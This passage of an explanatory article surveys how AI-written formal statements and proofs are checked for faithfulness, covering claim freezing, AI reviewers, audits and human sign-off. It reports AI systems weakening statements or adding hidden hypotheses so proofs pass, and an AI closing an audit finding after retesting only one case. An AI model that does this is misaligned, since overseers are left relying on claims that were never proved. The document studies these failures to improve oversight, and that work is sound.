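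More computation would not have shown which version the author meant. The author can settle this by saying which one, because the author chooses what the claim means. An author can likewise decide whether "natural number" includes 0, or whether a limit applies to each account or to all accounts combined.

The author cannot settle the mathematics this way. In the polynomial example, the author cannot make n exist but can add its existence as a hypothesis. This changes the claim, so a strict reviewer would not call the result a faithful translation. But every reader can then see the assumption, and nobody has to solve the equation first.

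If the author isn't available, Eigner and colleagues use default readings, which they publish before running any tool. This prevents the software from choosing the reading that is easiest to prove. When one reading could be true and another false, as with 0.37, the software tests both.

A formal statement can match the published problem and still leave unanswered the question that many mathematicians cared about. OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains two theorems, one for fluid in unlimited space and one for a periodic flow. Both allow the prover to choose an external force acting on the fluid as well as its starting state. The official prize problem permits this, but Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", probably meaning the external force.

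### Auditing a claim

The procedure that Eigner and colleagues propose starts before anybody looks at the Lean file. An auditor, who may be a person or an AI, works through these steps:

1. Freeze the claim in the author's words. List its objects, quantifiers, hypotheses and conclusion, what it takes for granted, and every reading of anything ambiguous. Record whether the author needs a faithful argument as well as a faithful statement.
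2. Extract the claims from the source again, work out which artefact checks each one, and compare the result with the coverage map that came with the work.
3. Run the mechanical checks, including a search for default values that may hide a missing object.
4. Read each artefact back literally in ordinary language.
5. Change one hypothesis, constant or piece of data at a time and run the check again.
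6. Log every deviation from the frozen claim.
7. Propose a verdict for each claim.

The auditor sees only the frozen claim, the source and the final artefacts. The auditor gets no explanation from the AI that wrote the proof, because it might persuade the auditor that a changed statement is equivalent. Once the claim is frozen, nobody may replace it with an easier one, add an undisclosed hypothesis or silently repair the author's argument without a person's approval.

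A literal read-back describes what the artefact does and leaves out what its author hoped it would do. In the test on n³ − n, MATLAB checked that 6 divides the expression for each of the six possible remainders of n. These cases cover every n, but the reason they do was given only in a code comment, which MATLAB had not checked. The read-back showed this gap, so the software marked the artefact as a partial match. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation back into ordinary language can itself be unfaithful. An AI that misread the claim when writing the Lean statement may repeat the mistake when reading it back.

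A useful second test is to change one part of the formal statement at a time and recheck the proof, because this doesn't depend on anybody's paraphrase. If the frozen claim depends on a hypothesis and the proof still passes without it, either the hypothesis was unnecessary or the formal statement isn't about what the reviewer thought. A failure is harder to interpret because the theorem may have become false or the old proof may just not fit the new wording, so the reviewer should also look for a counterexample. For `transfer_total` without `Covered`, balances of 3 and 10 with an amount of 5 are a counterexample.

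The auditor grades each deviation as critical, major or minor. A critical deviation changes the statement or makes a report of success false, and it stops the audit until a person decides what to do. A major one changes a quantitative detail, leaves a claim unchecked or misstates how much the checks covered. A minor one is a difference in representation that nobody has yet proved harmless. The first two grades overlap, since changing a number in a theorem also changes the statement. The fifth derivative could count as either, and it is safer to treat any change to the claim under review as critical.

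The audit ends with one of five verdicts for each claim. If several apply, the auditor gives the one nearest the top of this table:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example from the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something other than the claim | The claim covers every transfer and the theorem covers only affordable ones |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the artefact is faithful | The owner has not said whether "a transfer" includes one that the sender can't afford |
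| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The AI cannot prove the version without `Covered` |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The owner supplied a proof and the AI used another |
| Faithful | The checks found no difference | The theorem covers exactly the transfers that the owner described |

The verdict depends on which claim is under review. The natural verdict is "proof changed" for OpenAI's main Navier–Stokes theorem, taken with its written proof, and "statement changed" for the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives. A report that covers only the main theorem would omit the changed statement, which matters to anyone who relies on the estimate.

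Before the work starts, a person states the claims, the conditions for accepting a result and any reading that must not be left to a default rule. After the tools have run, the person reviews the readings they used, any claims they split and any read-backs that match only in part. If a reading is wrong, the person restates the claim and the tools run again, with the old run kept on record.

The third point comes after the audit, when the person decides how to handle each open deviation. They can ask for a faithful retry, accept the deviation with a label, approve a new version of the claim, or stop and list what remains unproved. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper.

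Eigner and colleagues have not evaluated the procedure. Their worked example has two short claims and stops before the audit, and they have not measured how many deviations an audit finds or how long it takes. In their software, the same AI writes the formal versions for all the tools, the read-backs and the audit, so it can repeat a misreading across them. They suggest repeating a sample of audits with a different model or a human reviewer. Until somebody does this, the procedure is best understood as a sensible checklist. Freezing the claim is probably its most valuable step, since the later steps need a fixed claim for comparison.

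### Establishing what is wanted

Freezing a claim is useful only if its owner has thought it through. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a way to think a claim through before an AI writes any Lean. Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed a group of AI agents for five weeks. They produced mathematical proofs, a verified compiler and a processor design, which he submitted for manufacture. He did not review any of the proofs.

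Hickey first writes the objective in ordinary prose. Agents then search it for inconsistencies, gaps, cases it should cover and cases it deliberately leaves out. Next, the human answers questions in a recorded interview, and those answers are treated as the authority on what is wanted. The result is a consistent set of prose requirements and the criteria for accepting the work. Hickey registers both before the work begins, so that nobody can later redefine success to fit what the agents managed to prove.

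Two of his other rules deal with hypotheses such as `Covered`. An agent trying to prove a statement may never weaken it to make the proof work, because changing a statement is a design decision. A theorem may depend on an unproved hypothesis, but the hypothesis must appear in the statement, labelled either as still to be proved or as belonging to another field, such as semiconductor physics.

To make the result easier to read, Hickey asks the agents for a simplified restatement of each specification. He calls these restatements certificates, but they are unrelated to the solver certificates described earlier. Lean's kernel checks that the original statement implies the simplified one. The simplified statement may therefore omit part of what the agents proved, but it cannot be stronger than the original.

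For example, suppose the ledger has two accounts, with balances of 3 and 10. A restatement of `transfer_total` could be that after a transfer of 2 from the first account to the second, the total is 13. This is much easier to read than the general theorem and also tests the definitions. If the AI had defined `total` as 0, the general theorem would still pass, but nobody could prove that the total is 13.

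The owner can also ask for the same restatement with a transfer of 5. The agents can't supply it, because `Covered` excludes that case and the total would be 15. Hickey recommends this kind of questioning, in which the human asks for a hypothesis to be justified or an assumption to be changed and gets an answer that the kernel has checked. But the human has to think of the question, and an owner who saw only the transfer of 2 would have no reason to suspect a problem.

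The method still takes a lot of a person's time. In just under five days, Hickey recorded about 37 hours of engagement, or more than seven hours a day. That figure includes all his work with the agents, so we can't tell from it how long he spent reading statements. He reports that no incorrect proof entered the project's record, which is what a kernel should ensure, but this isn't evidence that the statements mean what he intended, and the paper describes no independent audit of their meaning. He acknowledges that the project had a single, very experienced user, so an owner without training in formal methods may find the restatements harder to judge.

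### What should happen to an uncovered transfer?

The ledger's owner wanted a transfer never to change the total. Read literally, the AI's theorem is that for any ledger with finitely many accounts, any sender and receiver, and any amount up to the sender's balance, the total is the same before and after the transfer. The owner's claim did not include the condition "up to the sender's balance". If the owner meant every transfer, this is a critical deviation, and the owner has to decide what to do about it.

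An interview at the start would have raised the question of what should happen when somebody tries to send 5 from a balance of 3. The owner has at least four possible answers:

| Decision | Balances afterwards, starting from 3 and 10 | Effect on the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the transfer | 3 and 10, with an error | No need for `Covered` |
| Cut it down to the available balance | 0 and 13 | No need for `Covered` |
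| Assume that it never arises | Unspecified, although the present code gives 0 and 15 | `Covered` stays, and somebody has to check every caller |
| Allow an overdraft | −2 and 15 | No need for `Covered`, but balances must be integers |

The first, second and fourth designs all keep the total at 13, and the third keeps it constant whenever `Covered` holds. Lean can verify any of them, but which one to use depends on what the ledger is for. Reducing the amount might suit a bank collecting a fee from a nearly empty account. It would be a bad way to pay a supplier, who would receive 3 and might treat the invoice as settled.

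If the owner decides that uncovered transfers never arise, the AI's theorem is faithful to the clarified claim. Under Hickey's rule, `Covered` must then be labelled either as a condition that somebody still has to prove every caller meets, or as an assumption the owner accepts about software outside the proof.

Suppose the owner chooses rejection. The function can return `some` new ledger when it succeeds and `none` when it refuses:

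```lean
def transfer (l : Ledger Account) (sender receiver : Account)
    (amount : Nat) : Option (Ledger Account) :=
  if amount ≤ l sender then
    let debited : Ledger Account :=
      Function.update l sender (l sender - amount)
    some (Function.update debited receiver (debited receiver + amount))
  else none

theorem transfer_total (l l' : Ledger Account)
    (sender receiver : Account) (amount : Nat)
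    (h : transfer l sender receiver amount = some l') :
    total l' = total l
```

The theorem has a hypothesis again, but `h` means only that the transfer succeeded and produced the ledger `l'`. When a transfer fails, there is no new ledger whose total could be wrong.

The new statement is still too weak, as the reviewer can find out by changing the code. A `transfer` that always returns `none` satisfies the theorem, because no transfer ever succeeds. So the owner needs to freeze a further requirement about when a transfer should succeed:

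```lean
theorem transfer_succeeds (l : Ledger Account)
    (sender receiver : Account) (amount : Nat) :
    (∃ l', transfer l sender receiver amount = some l') ↔
      amount ≤ l sender
```

This rules out the function that refuses everything. If the AI made the smaller mistake of writing `<` instead of `≤` in the code, nobody could spend their whole balance. The theorem about the total would still pass, but `transfer_succeeds` would fail when the amount equals the balance.

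A `transfer` that returned the ledger unchanged whenever the sender had enough money would satisfy both theorems. The owner therefore also has to require that, when the sender and receiver are different, the sender's balance falls by the amount, the receiver's rises by the same amount and every other balance stays the same. Requiring only that the receiver gets the money would let the function take it from a third account without changing the total.

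## How accurately people and AI reviewers judge meaning

Both experienced people and AI reviewers, which are language models that judge artefacts, miss differences when they compare a theorem with a claim. Researchers have measured how often each group makes mistakes, but on different material.

### People reading formal statements

The mathematician Terence Tao missed an error of this kind in work on the prime number theorem, as he recounts in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026). GitHub Copilot had translated an informal inequality into Lean. Tao reviewed the Lean statement, and the proof-finding system AlphaProof quickly proved it. But several of the divisions were between natural numbers, so Lean rounded 3/2 down to 1 and treated n^(3/2) as n. Tao thinks he probably didn't review the statement carefully enough.

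Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. Participants judged whether a set of specifications would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how things change over time. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is about as accurate as guessing on a yes-or-no question.

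Participants were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data don't support the common belief that people can easily understand formal specifications.

The 45% figure may not apply to Lean reviewers, because comparing a theorem with a sentence is a different task from working out everything a set of timing conditions allows, and a Lean reviewer can also test definitions on examples. The overconfidence is more likely to apply, and is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's certainty as evidence.

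In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), AI agents translated a logic textbook into Lean. Reviewers with graduate training in the subject and experience of Lean spent about six person-months reviewing the result. They raised more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Some of the rewrites may have improved the style without correcting an error, and nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

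Benchmarks contain errors too. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a manual review of a benchmark for verified programs, in which its creators found about a tenth of the specifications too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the task, more than a quarter in total. This count doesn't separate specifications written by people from those translated by software. Error rates for human-written statements alone are harder to find, partly because evaluations of AI reviewers often assume that such statements are correct.

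### Translating a statement back into English

The simplest AI reviewer is a single call to a language model, which receives the requirement and the formal artefact and judges whether they agree. Amster and colleagues argue that seeing the requirement first distorts the model's reading. A model told that a program is supposed to sort a list will tend to find sorting in the specification even if it isn't there.

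The tool claimcheck uses two model calls to check whether an artefact matches its requirement. A translator describes the artefact in plain English without seeing the requirement. A judge then compares this description with the requirement, without seeing the artefact. In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification described an array without its last element. The translator wrote "all elements except the last one", and the judge reported the mismatch.

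Each of the benchmark's 3,234 items pairs a requirement with a formal artefact. The artefacts are either statements of Putnam mathematics competition problems in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, or specifications of short textbook programs in Dafny, a language for verified software. Amster and colleagues made many of the faulty items by changing a correct statement, for example by negating it or altering a number. About a third of all items contain a harmless rewrite, such as a double negation, so a reviewer can't do well just by spotting edits.

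Accuracy here means macro recall, which is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that a reviewer accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejects. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
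| claimcheck, with the artefact also shown to the judge | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck scores 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain single call and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the single call that has the list. The second comparison is fairer because claimcheck's judge has the same list.

Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the single call with the list rejected about 30% of the faithful statements, and claimcheck rejected about 13%. But claimcheck also let through 11.6% of the faulty Lean statements, compared with 4.1% for the single call. Despite its lower score, the single call is therefore the better choice on Lean for someone who would rather investigate a false alarm than accept a wrong theorem. On Dafny, claimcheck had lower rates of both kinds of error.

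Amster and colleagues also changed parts of the tool to see which ones helped:

- Showing the requirement to the translator lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of faults caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, which supports the idea that the requirement biases a reader.
- Showing the artefact to the judge cost 1.4 to 4.5 points.
- Removing the translation from the version whose judge sees the artefact cost a further 2.8 to 6.0 points.
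- Removing some of the benchmark's harmless rewrites from the list changed the score by at most 0.8 points, so the list was not simply giving away the answers.

The choice of model can matter more than the method. Claimcheck's main results used Claude Haiku 4.5 as translator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. A plain single call to Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8, beating those results in every language except Dafny. In a test of the version whose judge also sees the artefact, Gemini with the translation step scored within a point of its own single call with the list. Two weaker judges gained much more, up to 27 points over their own plain single calls.

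The benchmark's faults are often easier to spot than the ones a reviewer will meet. Negated statements make up 92% of the faulty Isabelle pairs and 83% of the faulty Rocq pairs. None of the four kinds of fault in the Lean set involves adding a hypothesis, which was the fault in the ledger's theorem. Every artefact is a single short statement or contract, so the scores may not hold for a theorem whose meaning depends on 24 definitions. The benchmark also treats the original human-written statements as faithful, so a reviewer loses marks for finding a real error in one.

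An earlier test of translation gave the opposite result. Amster and colleagues report that the Mathesis project compared the two methods on Lean statements written by a model and labelled by people. The direct judge scored 0.85 and the translation method 0.65 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Both used DeepSeek-V3, an older model. But AI-written statements are closer to what a reviewer receives than edited competition problems, so it's still unclear whether hiding the requirement helps in practice.

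Running a specification can reveal faults that reviewers miss when they read it. In Verus-SpecGym, another project that Amster and colleagues cite, an AI judge missed a quarter of the failures that an executable test had found.

### An audit that found almost nothing

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used AI reviewers to check specifications for code in real projects. The study started from software issues, mostly bug reports, with known fixes. AI agents specified the corrected behaviour in three formal languages and one structured form of English. The audit covered 3,002 bundles, each containing one issue and its materials in one of these languages.

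Four AI auditors with different jobs attacked each bundle. They worked separately from the agents that built it and didn't see the known fix.

| Role | What the auditor tries to produce | No fault found | Fault found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | An unjustified step between the verified model and the real code | 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Strength | A wrong program that meets the specification | 2,997 | 2 | 2 |
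| Faithfulness | A case where the specification and the issue disagree | 3,002 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | The fix, worked out from what the specification reveals | 2,984 | 18 | 0 |

(The strength row adds up to only 3,001.) The separate roles make the auditors look for different things. In the strength role, the auditor has to produce an actual program, and a verifier checks whether the specification accepts it, so they can't report a vague suspicion as a fault.

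Ma and colleagues explain that their method makes findings rare, because they sent a specification back for revision whenever an attack succeeded during construction. The table, with its clean record for faithfulness, therefore mostly counts the faults that remained after repairs.

The auditors can find faults when there are many. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications for 500 of the issues without this repair process, and three auditors voted on each specification. They rejected 54% of the specifications for the Python verifier Nagini, 40% for Velvet, a verifier built on Lean, and 39% for Lean itself. The most common fault was a lack of faithfulness, usually because the specification left out part of the behaviour the issue required.

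Ma and colleagues also ran the audit on specifications that Opus had written alongside its own fixes. The auditors rejected 92.3% of the specifications whose fixes failed the project's hidden tests and 50.5% of those whose fixes passed. They hadn't seen the fixes or the test results, so this is good evidence that they were detecting real faults, though it doesn't show how many they missed.

That missing number determines how much a clean audit is worth. Let f be the share of the 3,002 bundles that are unfaithful, and d the share of those faults that the auditor would catch. The expected number of findings is 3,002 × f × d. If every catch is independent, the auditor has at least a 5% chance of finding nothing as long as f × d is below about 0.1%. The number of unfaithful bundles that could remain depends heavily on d:

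| Share of remaining faults the auditor would catch | Unfaithful bundles that could remain |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 3 |
| 10% | About 30 |
| 1% | About 300 |

Auditors probably catch a smaller share of the remaining faults than they would of faults in new specifications. Similar auditors had already looked for faults in these specifications during construction, and the agents had repaired the ones those auditors found, so the faults most likely to remain are those that such auditors tend to miss.

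Each auditor also had a limited budget. A longer search or a different model might find a fault that these auditors missed. Ma and colleagues describe the result only as the failure of one particular attack by one particular attacker.

### The 26 textbooks

AI reviewers also did most of the faithfulness checks in Meta's translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AutoformBot, which coordinates thousands of AI agents. It produced ATLAS, which has more than 45,000 Lean declarations in about 500,000 lines. Rammal and colleagues conclude that translating the core of graduate mathematics into Lean is now technically and economically feasible.

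According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), ATLAS follows the approach of the RepoProver project. In RepoProver, some agents write the statements, others prove them, and separate AI reviewers compare the statements with the source and check code quality.

Jack McCarthy reported fatal errors in one of the books, which suggests that the AI reviewers missed a great deal. One critic's reading of one book can't provide an error rate for the whole library, and nobody seems to have published one. Meta doesn't seem to have published a reply to McCarthy. In its slides about the project, Meta lists working with Lean experts on faithfulness and "anti-cheating" as a next step.

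These problems weaken Rammal and colleagues' conclusion about feasibility but don't rule it out. The project shows that AI can produce Lean code on this scale, but not that the code contains the mathematics in the textbooks. Correcting 45,000 declarations could cost far more than generating them.

Other projects are more cautious about AI review. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, uses AI to judge whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one. Its policy says this is not expert review. Tau Ceti, a Lean library written by AI agents, initially treats AI-written definitions as untrusted. Its developers gain confidence in a definition from adversarial review and from later results that use it. Those results are useful evidence because a wrong definition often makes a familiar theorem impossible to prove. This evidence is weaker if an AI can adjust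 the theorem to fit the definition.

### Comparing independent readings

A reviewer can ask two AIs to write a formal statement separately and use software to compare the results, instead of asking an AI whether the statement is faithful. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) calls his version the Formal Context Protocol.

The protocol is meant to prevent false assurance, which happens when a process certifies that an artefact meets a requirement but the artefact violates what the author meant. To measure this in experiments, Shashank uses a "gold" reading, a formal version of the requirement that stands for the author's intention. The protocol never uses the gold reading.

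For each requirement, two AI agents each write a formal reading without seeing the artefact or each other's work. Software then searches for a behaviour that one reading accepts and the other rejects.

Suppose one agent reads the ledger's requirement as "no transfer changes the total", and the other reads it as "no transfer that the sender can afford changes the total". The software could return a transfer of 5 that changes balances of 3 and 10 into 0 and 15. At least one reading must be wrong, and the owner can decide which from the example, without reading any formal language.

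The comparison also takes the other requirements into account. If another rule requires the ledger to refuse any transfer the sender can't afford, the example breaks that rule. The two readings then agree on every behaviour the other rules allow, so the software doesn't ask the owner to choose between them.

Shashank tested the protocol, FCP, on four hardware designs. Trusting the formal checks that AI agents had written for these designs would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%), while FCP certified none of them. All 98 AI-written readings were valid in the formal language, but only 44 matched the gold reading.

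All 45 disagreements between the agents' hardware readings involved a real error. Agreement was a less reliable sign that the readings were correct. When the readings agreed, they were right in nine cases but shared an error in two, both times because the agents had misread the same ambiguous sentence.

The protocol achieved this record partly by leaving many decisions to people. On the correct reference designs, it accepted 31 of 104 AI-written readings without review. A looser rule accepted 64, but it also certified five violations on faulty designs. Both agents were wrong in four of the five.

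On ten programming tasks, code from three Claude models passed all its own tests but contained 33 violations. FCP certified three of these, all in a task about gift cards. A card could hold at most $500, and a load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The program had to reject any load that would exceed the limit, but the instructions didn't say whether the bonus counted toward it.

Under the gold reading, the bonus didn't count toward the limit, so the program had to accept a load of $495.01 onto an empty card. Both agents and all three models that wrote the code counted the bonus and rejected that load. Another AI had marked the wording as ambiguous, but only for the requirement about the limit. FCP therefore certified a related requirement about loads, even though it depended on the same ambiguity.

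Shashank then added an agent instructed to adopt the reading nobody had chosen. This removed all three false certificates but held back 12 of 87 correct ones. He devised the step after seeing the failure, so it needs testing on new tasks.

Shashank planted the defects in the tasks himself. All the agents were Claude models, and the gold readings were written with help from the same model family. On 80 short requests based on someone else's benchmark, FCP was no better at finding problems than telling the model to ask questions before coding. Sixty of these requests had been deliberately made unclear, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP completed its review of 53 of them and asked a question backed by its solver on 34. The model on its own asked about 56 of the 60, but its questions had no solver evidence behind them.

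### When reviewers make the same mistake

The gift-card task shows why adding reviewers may not help much. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty statements, and a statement passes only if both accept it. Out of 1,000 faulty statements, the first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer's errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 90 of those, and only 10 get through. If both reviewers misread the same statements, all 100 get through, the same number as with one reviewer.

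In general:

```text
faults both reviewers miss
  = faults the first misses
    × share of those that the second also misses
```

Published accuracy figures usually give each reviewer's overall miss rate. The value of a second review depends on how often the second reviewer catches faults the first missed, which these figures don't show. The same applies to adding a third reviewer. If each reviewer misses 10% of the faults, three reviewers with independent errors would together miss 0.1%, but three who all misread the same statements would still miss 10%.

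Shashank cites earlier research showing that independently written programs fail together more often than chance would predict, and that different language models also make correlated errors. His own results fit this pattern, since all three models resolved a contradiction in the request in the same way in nine of the ten programming tasks. All three were Claude models, so models from different companies might agree less often.

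Reviewers can share a misreading because they have similar training, see the same persuasive explanation or face the same misleading notation. Giving them different jobs may help. One reviewer can translate the formal statement without seeing the claim, while another tries to write a wrong program that satisfies the statement. They may still make the same mistake, but they are less likely to make it for the same reason. Nobody has measured how much this reduces the errors they share.

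A second reviewer can also create more work. Claimcheck rejected about 13% of the faithful Lean statements in its test. If two reviewers each had that false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, about 24% of faithful statements would receive at least one rejection.

A person and an AI can miss the same mistake. In Tao's example, Copilot wrote division that meant something different in Lean from what it appeared to mean, and Tao didn't notice. Combining a person and an AI may well still be better than using two copies of the same model, because they might be more likely to make different mistakes.

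No study appears to have given people and AI reviewers the same formal statements and compared both with independently established answers. The 45% from Siu and colleagues and claimcheck's score of 87.9 on Lean measure different things on different tasks, so they can't show which kind of reviewer is more accurate. A useful study would use statements written by AI systems for real projects and give human reviewers a realistic amount of time. It would also need to record which faults each reviewer missed, because totals alone can't show how many extra faults a second reviewer finds.

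## Deciding which judgements a person must make

Nobody knows whether people or AI reviewers read formal statements more accurately, so accuracy alone can't settle who should review what. Four questions about the judgement itself help to assign it:

1. Can a deterministic tool decide it?
2. Does the answer depend on what someone intended?
3. What would a mistake cost, and could anyone reverse it?
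4. Must someone answer for the decision?

Tools should be used for any question they can settle, because anyone can rerun a tool and get the same answer. They can partly settle even some questions that seem to need judgement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a check for theorems that apply to nothing because their hypotheses contradict each other. The software replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the hypotheses are probably contradictory, since contradictory hypotheses can prove anything. Mei and Douglas added this check after an AI reviewer approved a statement about Fresnel integrals that had this fault.

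An AI can list the possible readings of a claim, but only the claim's owner can say which one is right. The consequences of a mistake determine how much checking is worthwhile. A wrong definition in a library that nobody uses yet is easy to fix, while a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. A law, a contract or a journal's rules may also hold a named person responsible for a decision. An AI reviewer can recommend an answer in such cases, but nobody can discipline or sue it.

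In the table below, a threat model is a list of the attacks and failures a system should withstand, and a waiver is permission to go ahead despite a failed check.

| Judgement | Can a tool decide it? | Depends on intention? | If the answer is wrong | Who answers for it? | Assign to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof validity | Yes | No | People rely on a false theorem until someone rechecks it | Whoever chose the checkers | Tool |
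| Axioms used | Yes, against a permitted list | No | The theorem may depend on a false assumption | Whoever set the list | Tool |
| Match to the challenge statement | Yes | No | The proof is of a different theorem | Whoever approved the challenge | Tool |
| Meaning of definitions | Partly, by testing examples | Partly | Every theorem that uses them means something else | The claim's owner | AI reviewer, with human confirmation |
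| Choice between readings | No | Yes | The proof answers the wrong question | The claim's owner | Person |
| Threat model and scope | No | Yes | Nobody examines the part that fails | The system's owner | Person |
| Waivers | No | Partly | A known fault goes into use | A named approver | Person |
| Severity of findings | Partly, with a scoring rule | Partly | An urgent repair waits | Whoever sets priorities | AI reviewer, with human confirmation |
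| Closure of a finding | Partly, by rerunning the failed case | Partly | The fault remains and nobody is looking for it | Whoever closes it | AI reviewer, with human confirmation |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | No | Yes | The loss may be irreversible | The system's owner | Person |

Human confirmation is useful when an AI closes an audit finding. Suppose an AI audits the bank's Rust program and reports that a transfer can change the total. A programmer makes the function refuse any amount above the sender's balance. The AI tries to send 5 from a balance of 3 and closes the finding when the function refuses. But a credit can still push the receiver's balance past the `u64` limit and wrap it round to a small number, which also changes the total. The AI retested only the example in the finding, so somebody has to compare the repair with the whole finding.

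A person must approve waivers because they override the other checks. In Mei and Douglas's project, AI agents may correct a statement that fails a check and submit it again. If it still fails, for instance because the reference work contains a misprint, only a human expert may grant a waiver.

### Reading only the specification

The best argument for Miranda's division of labour, in which people leave the proof to the kernel, is that the statement, definitions and assumptions are the parts that record what somebody meant. Several projects already work this way. Hickey reserves his attention for statements, designs and rulings. *Counting by the Book* (2026) describes a Lean verification of Alaska's ranked-choice elections in which AI models helped construct the proofs, while the authors wrote or personally reviewed every major definition and theorem statement. Yanahama and Sannai want human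 review of meaning to become a quality standard for AI-written formalisations.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura similarly expects engineers to spend more of their time writing specifications. He points out that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values as well as logic, so it matters who decides what "correct" means. A formal specification at least makes that decision visible.

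A specification doesn't show what its author left out. The blog post *who watches the watchers* reports a crash in lean-zip, a compression library with machine-checked proofs. The proofs cover compression and decompression, but the module that opens ZIP archives has no theorems. It reads a size from the file and requests that much memory without checking whether the size is plausible, so a malicious file can crash the program. A reviewer could read every theorem carefully without finding this bug, so the reviewer also has to check which files have no theorems.

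People may also read specifications badly, and Miranda accepts that shallow reading remains a problem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them, particularly when AI writes both the specification and the proof. One way to test them is fuzzing, which runs software on large numbers of generated inputs. *EconCSLib* (2026), on a Lean library for economics and computation, leaves open how far people should go in checking translated statements, for example when authors submit papers to a conference.

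Miranda is right that people can leave proof checking to the kernel. But his list of what people must read is too short for software, where somebody must also decide which properties and which parts of the program need a specification.

### Leaving specification review to AI

At Tau Ceti, AI agents write and review a Lean library. People write the roadmaps that set its direction and the rubrics the AI reviewers use.

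The best argument for this arrangement is that there are too few qualified people to read everything, and AI reviewers are already fairly good at short statements, as the scores of about 88 to 93 in Amster and colleagues' measurements show. Mei and Douglas get further by combining AI review with mechanical checks. One AI compares the Lean statement directly with the original, and two others translate it back into English before comparing. Software then evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points, where possible, and looks for contradictory hypotheses. Any failed check blocks automatic acceptance.

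On three sets of labelled statements, 1.9% to 9.2% of those that passed all the checks were wrong. GPT-5.5 on its own did worse on every set, with error rates of 4.4% to 15.7%. Mei and Douglas used the method to translate about 1,000 entries from a reference work on mathematical functions in two person-months.

Human review is also imperfect. Mei and Douglas ran their checks on 617 statements from six research projects. They had assumed all the statements were correct, but experts who followed up the warnings found 205 defects.

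Eigner and colleagues reply that agreement between AI systems is not evidence of faithfulness, since the systems can share a misreading. The faults in Meta's 26 textbooks show what can happen when AI does most of the checking. De Moura has a different concern, that a vendor supplying both the AI and the verification has a conflict of interest. He is writing about proof checkers, but the concern applies more strongly to AI reviewers, since nobody can audit a language model the way they can audit a small kernel.

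Mei and Douglas still want human experts to choose the conventions for definitions and handle difficult cases, and people still choose Tau Ceti's goals by writing its roadmaps. Under those conditions, AI reviewers can reasonably do most of the reading, as long as mistakes are easy to correct. A library can usually repair a definition later, but a bank may not recover money it has already paid out.

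### Peer review for written proofs

Bastounis and colleagues argue that a written proof needs the same peer review as any other, even if an AI has produced a Lean version that compiles, because the Lean proof may not follow the written argument.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, calls for publication in peer-reviewed venues. It says responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors", whatever tools they used. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules reflect the same view.

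One objection to requiring human judgement is that referees can't keep up. Jason Rute called human understanding "the best test" of a formalised proof in a September 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, but he also predicted that human review would become a bottleneck. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes in September 2026 that independent review of a single report, OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes, was still incomplete. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts the following month.

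Reviewers also make mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten results that OpenAI published in August. One assessment reported an error in a proof about quantum games. In the proof, a bar over a symbol marked the probability of losing a round. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed the probability of losing into the probability of winning. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but that formula wasn't in the manuscript, so the reviewers withdrew the objection.

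The assessments still provided information that Lean could not. For one chapter, reviewers questioned how much of the method was new. For a second chapter, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones, because several steps were too compressed to check. Peer review is therefore most useful for written arguments that people want to learn from or reuse.

### What an audit report can claim

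Audit artefacts need more human judgement than proofs because most of their sentences have no kernel behind them. An AI can write a findings report in which some lines summarise tool output and others are opinions, all in the same confident style. A report on the ledger might contain these lines:

| Line in the report | What a tool can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| "Lean accepts `transfer_total`" | The whole claim | Nothing remains |
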